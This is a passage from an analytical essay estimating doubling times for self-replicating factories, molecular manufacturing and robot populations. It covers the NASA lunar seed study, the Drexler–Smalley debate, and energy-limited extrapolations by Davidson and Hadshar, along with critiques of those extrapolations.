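Engineers have also tried to design replicators from scratch. The best-known attempt is a 1980 NASA study of a factory on the Moon. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would use lunar soil and sunlight to build a copy of itself in about a year. The study allowed for the hardest parts to make, such as electronics, to be shipped from Earth, which makes the task much easier because it leaves out what may be the slowest step. A LessWrong user called lorentz manifold, who cites this line of research, estimates that large self-replicating systems would double in several months to a year. He or she considers the assumptions behind that range very pessimistic.

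Much shorter times would require much smaller machines. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed *molecular manufacturing*, in which tiny machines would build products by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. Small parts travel shorter distances, so they can repeat their movements more often. Drexler calculated that such a factory could make its own weight in products within hours.

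The chemist Richard Smalley objected that controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and that the many molecular "fingers" this requires would not fit in so small a space. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers and would guide whole molecules into place, as enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells) do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials that industry needs. Other critics point out that heat keeps molecules in constant motion, and that very small, clean surfaces tend to rearrange or stick together.

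Cells prove that molecular machines can reproduce, but not that they can make motors and steel beams. Nobody has built a factory of the kind Drexler described, so his figures are calculations about an untested design. Molecular machines would also need power. Binder argues that if they stored energy overnight and sent it across a country, the same chemical bonds and power lines would keep their doubling time in the range of weeks. If they did everything locally, he could not rule out a doubling time of several days.

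### Extrapolating to the Earth's energy limit

Davidson and Hadshar also ask how short doubling times would become before robots ran out of energy. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Five percent of that could power 10^14 humanoid robots as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids had been made when they wrote, so production could grow a billionfold. They assume that the doubling time starts at one year and falls tenfold each time the number of robots grows by a fixed number of orders of magnitude.

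| Case | Factors of ten needed | After billionfold growth | After 560-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5 | about 6 days | 3.4 months |
| Median | 3 | about 9 hours | 6 weeks |
| Aggressive | 1 | less than a second | 16 hours |

They do not predict the shortest of these times. They conclude only that industry could reach the days or weeks their animal comparisons suggest before running out of energy.

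The last column starts from the whole economy instead of from humanoids. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power today, and 5% of sunlight is about 560 times as much, or about nine doublings. Humanoids can double 30 times, a billionfold increase, because there are so few of them now, while the power stations, steelworks and machine tools that support them already exist in large numbers. Robots might therefore become far cheaper, but steelworks would have only about nine doublings in which to improve.

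Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this weakness, warning that another type of capital could hold back growth and lengthen the doubling time if it improves more slowly with experience and nothing can replace it. This caveat is important because smelting has little room left to improve.

Assuming a single experience curve is also a large extrapolation. The median case uses the rate for the American economy and extends it until costs have fallen a thousandfold. At 1.5% a year, TFP rises only about threefold in eighty years, so the data cover a small part of that range. Chips have improved by a factor of millions, but Davidson and Hadshar themselves call them an outlier. Most hardware would probably need several changes of design to become a thousand times cheaper, and the next design may not be ready when the old one stops improving.

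At such speeds, building robots would also take much more energy than running them. Suppose a 60-kilogram robot takes 50 megajoules per kilogram to make, which is between Binder's figures for steel (13) and aluminium (76). Making it then uses as much energy as running it at 100 watts for nearly a year. If the population doubled every week, building robots would use about 34 times as much power as running them. The same sunlight could then support about 3 trillion robots instead of 100 trillion.

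Solar power also limits how fast doubling can happen. Even ignoring batteries, long power lines and the cost of factories, Binder's film would take about seven hours to double at the minimum possible energy, and almost a day with processing delays. The median figure of nine hours is therefore close to the limit for that design, and the aggressive figure is not achievable.

All of these times also depend on industry reinvesting all of its output. The co-author pointed out in the discussion of the note that people currently consume about 80% of output, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.
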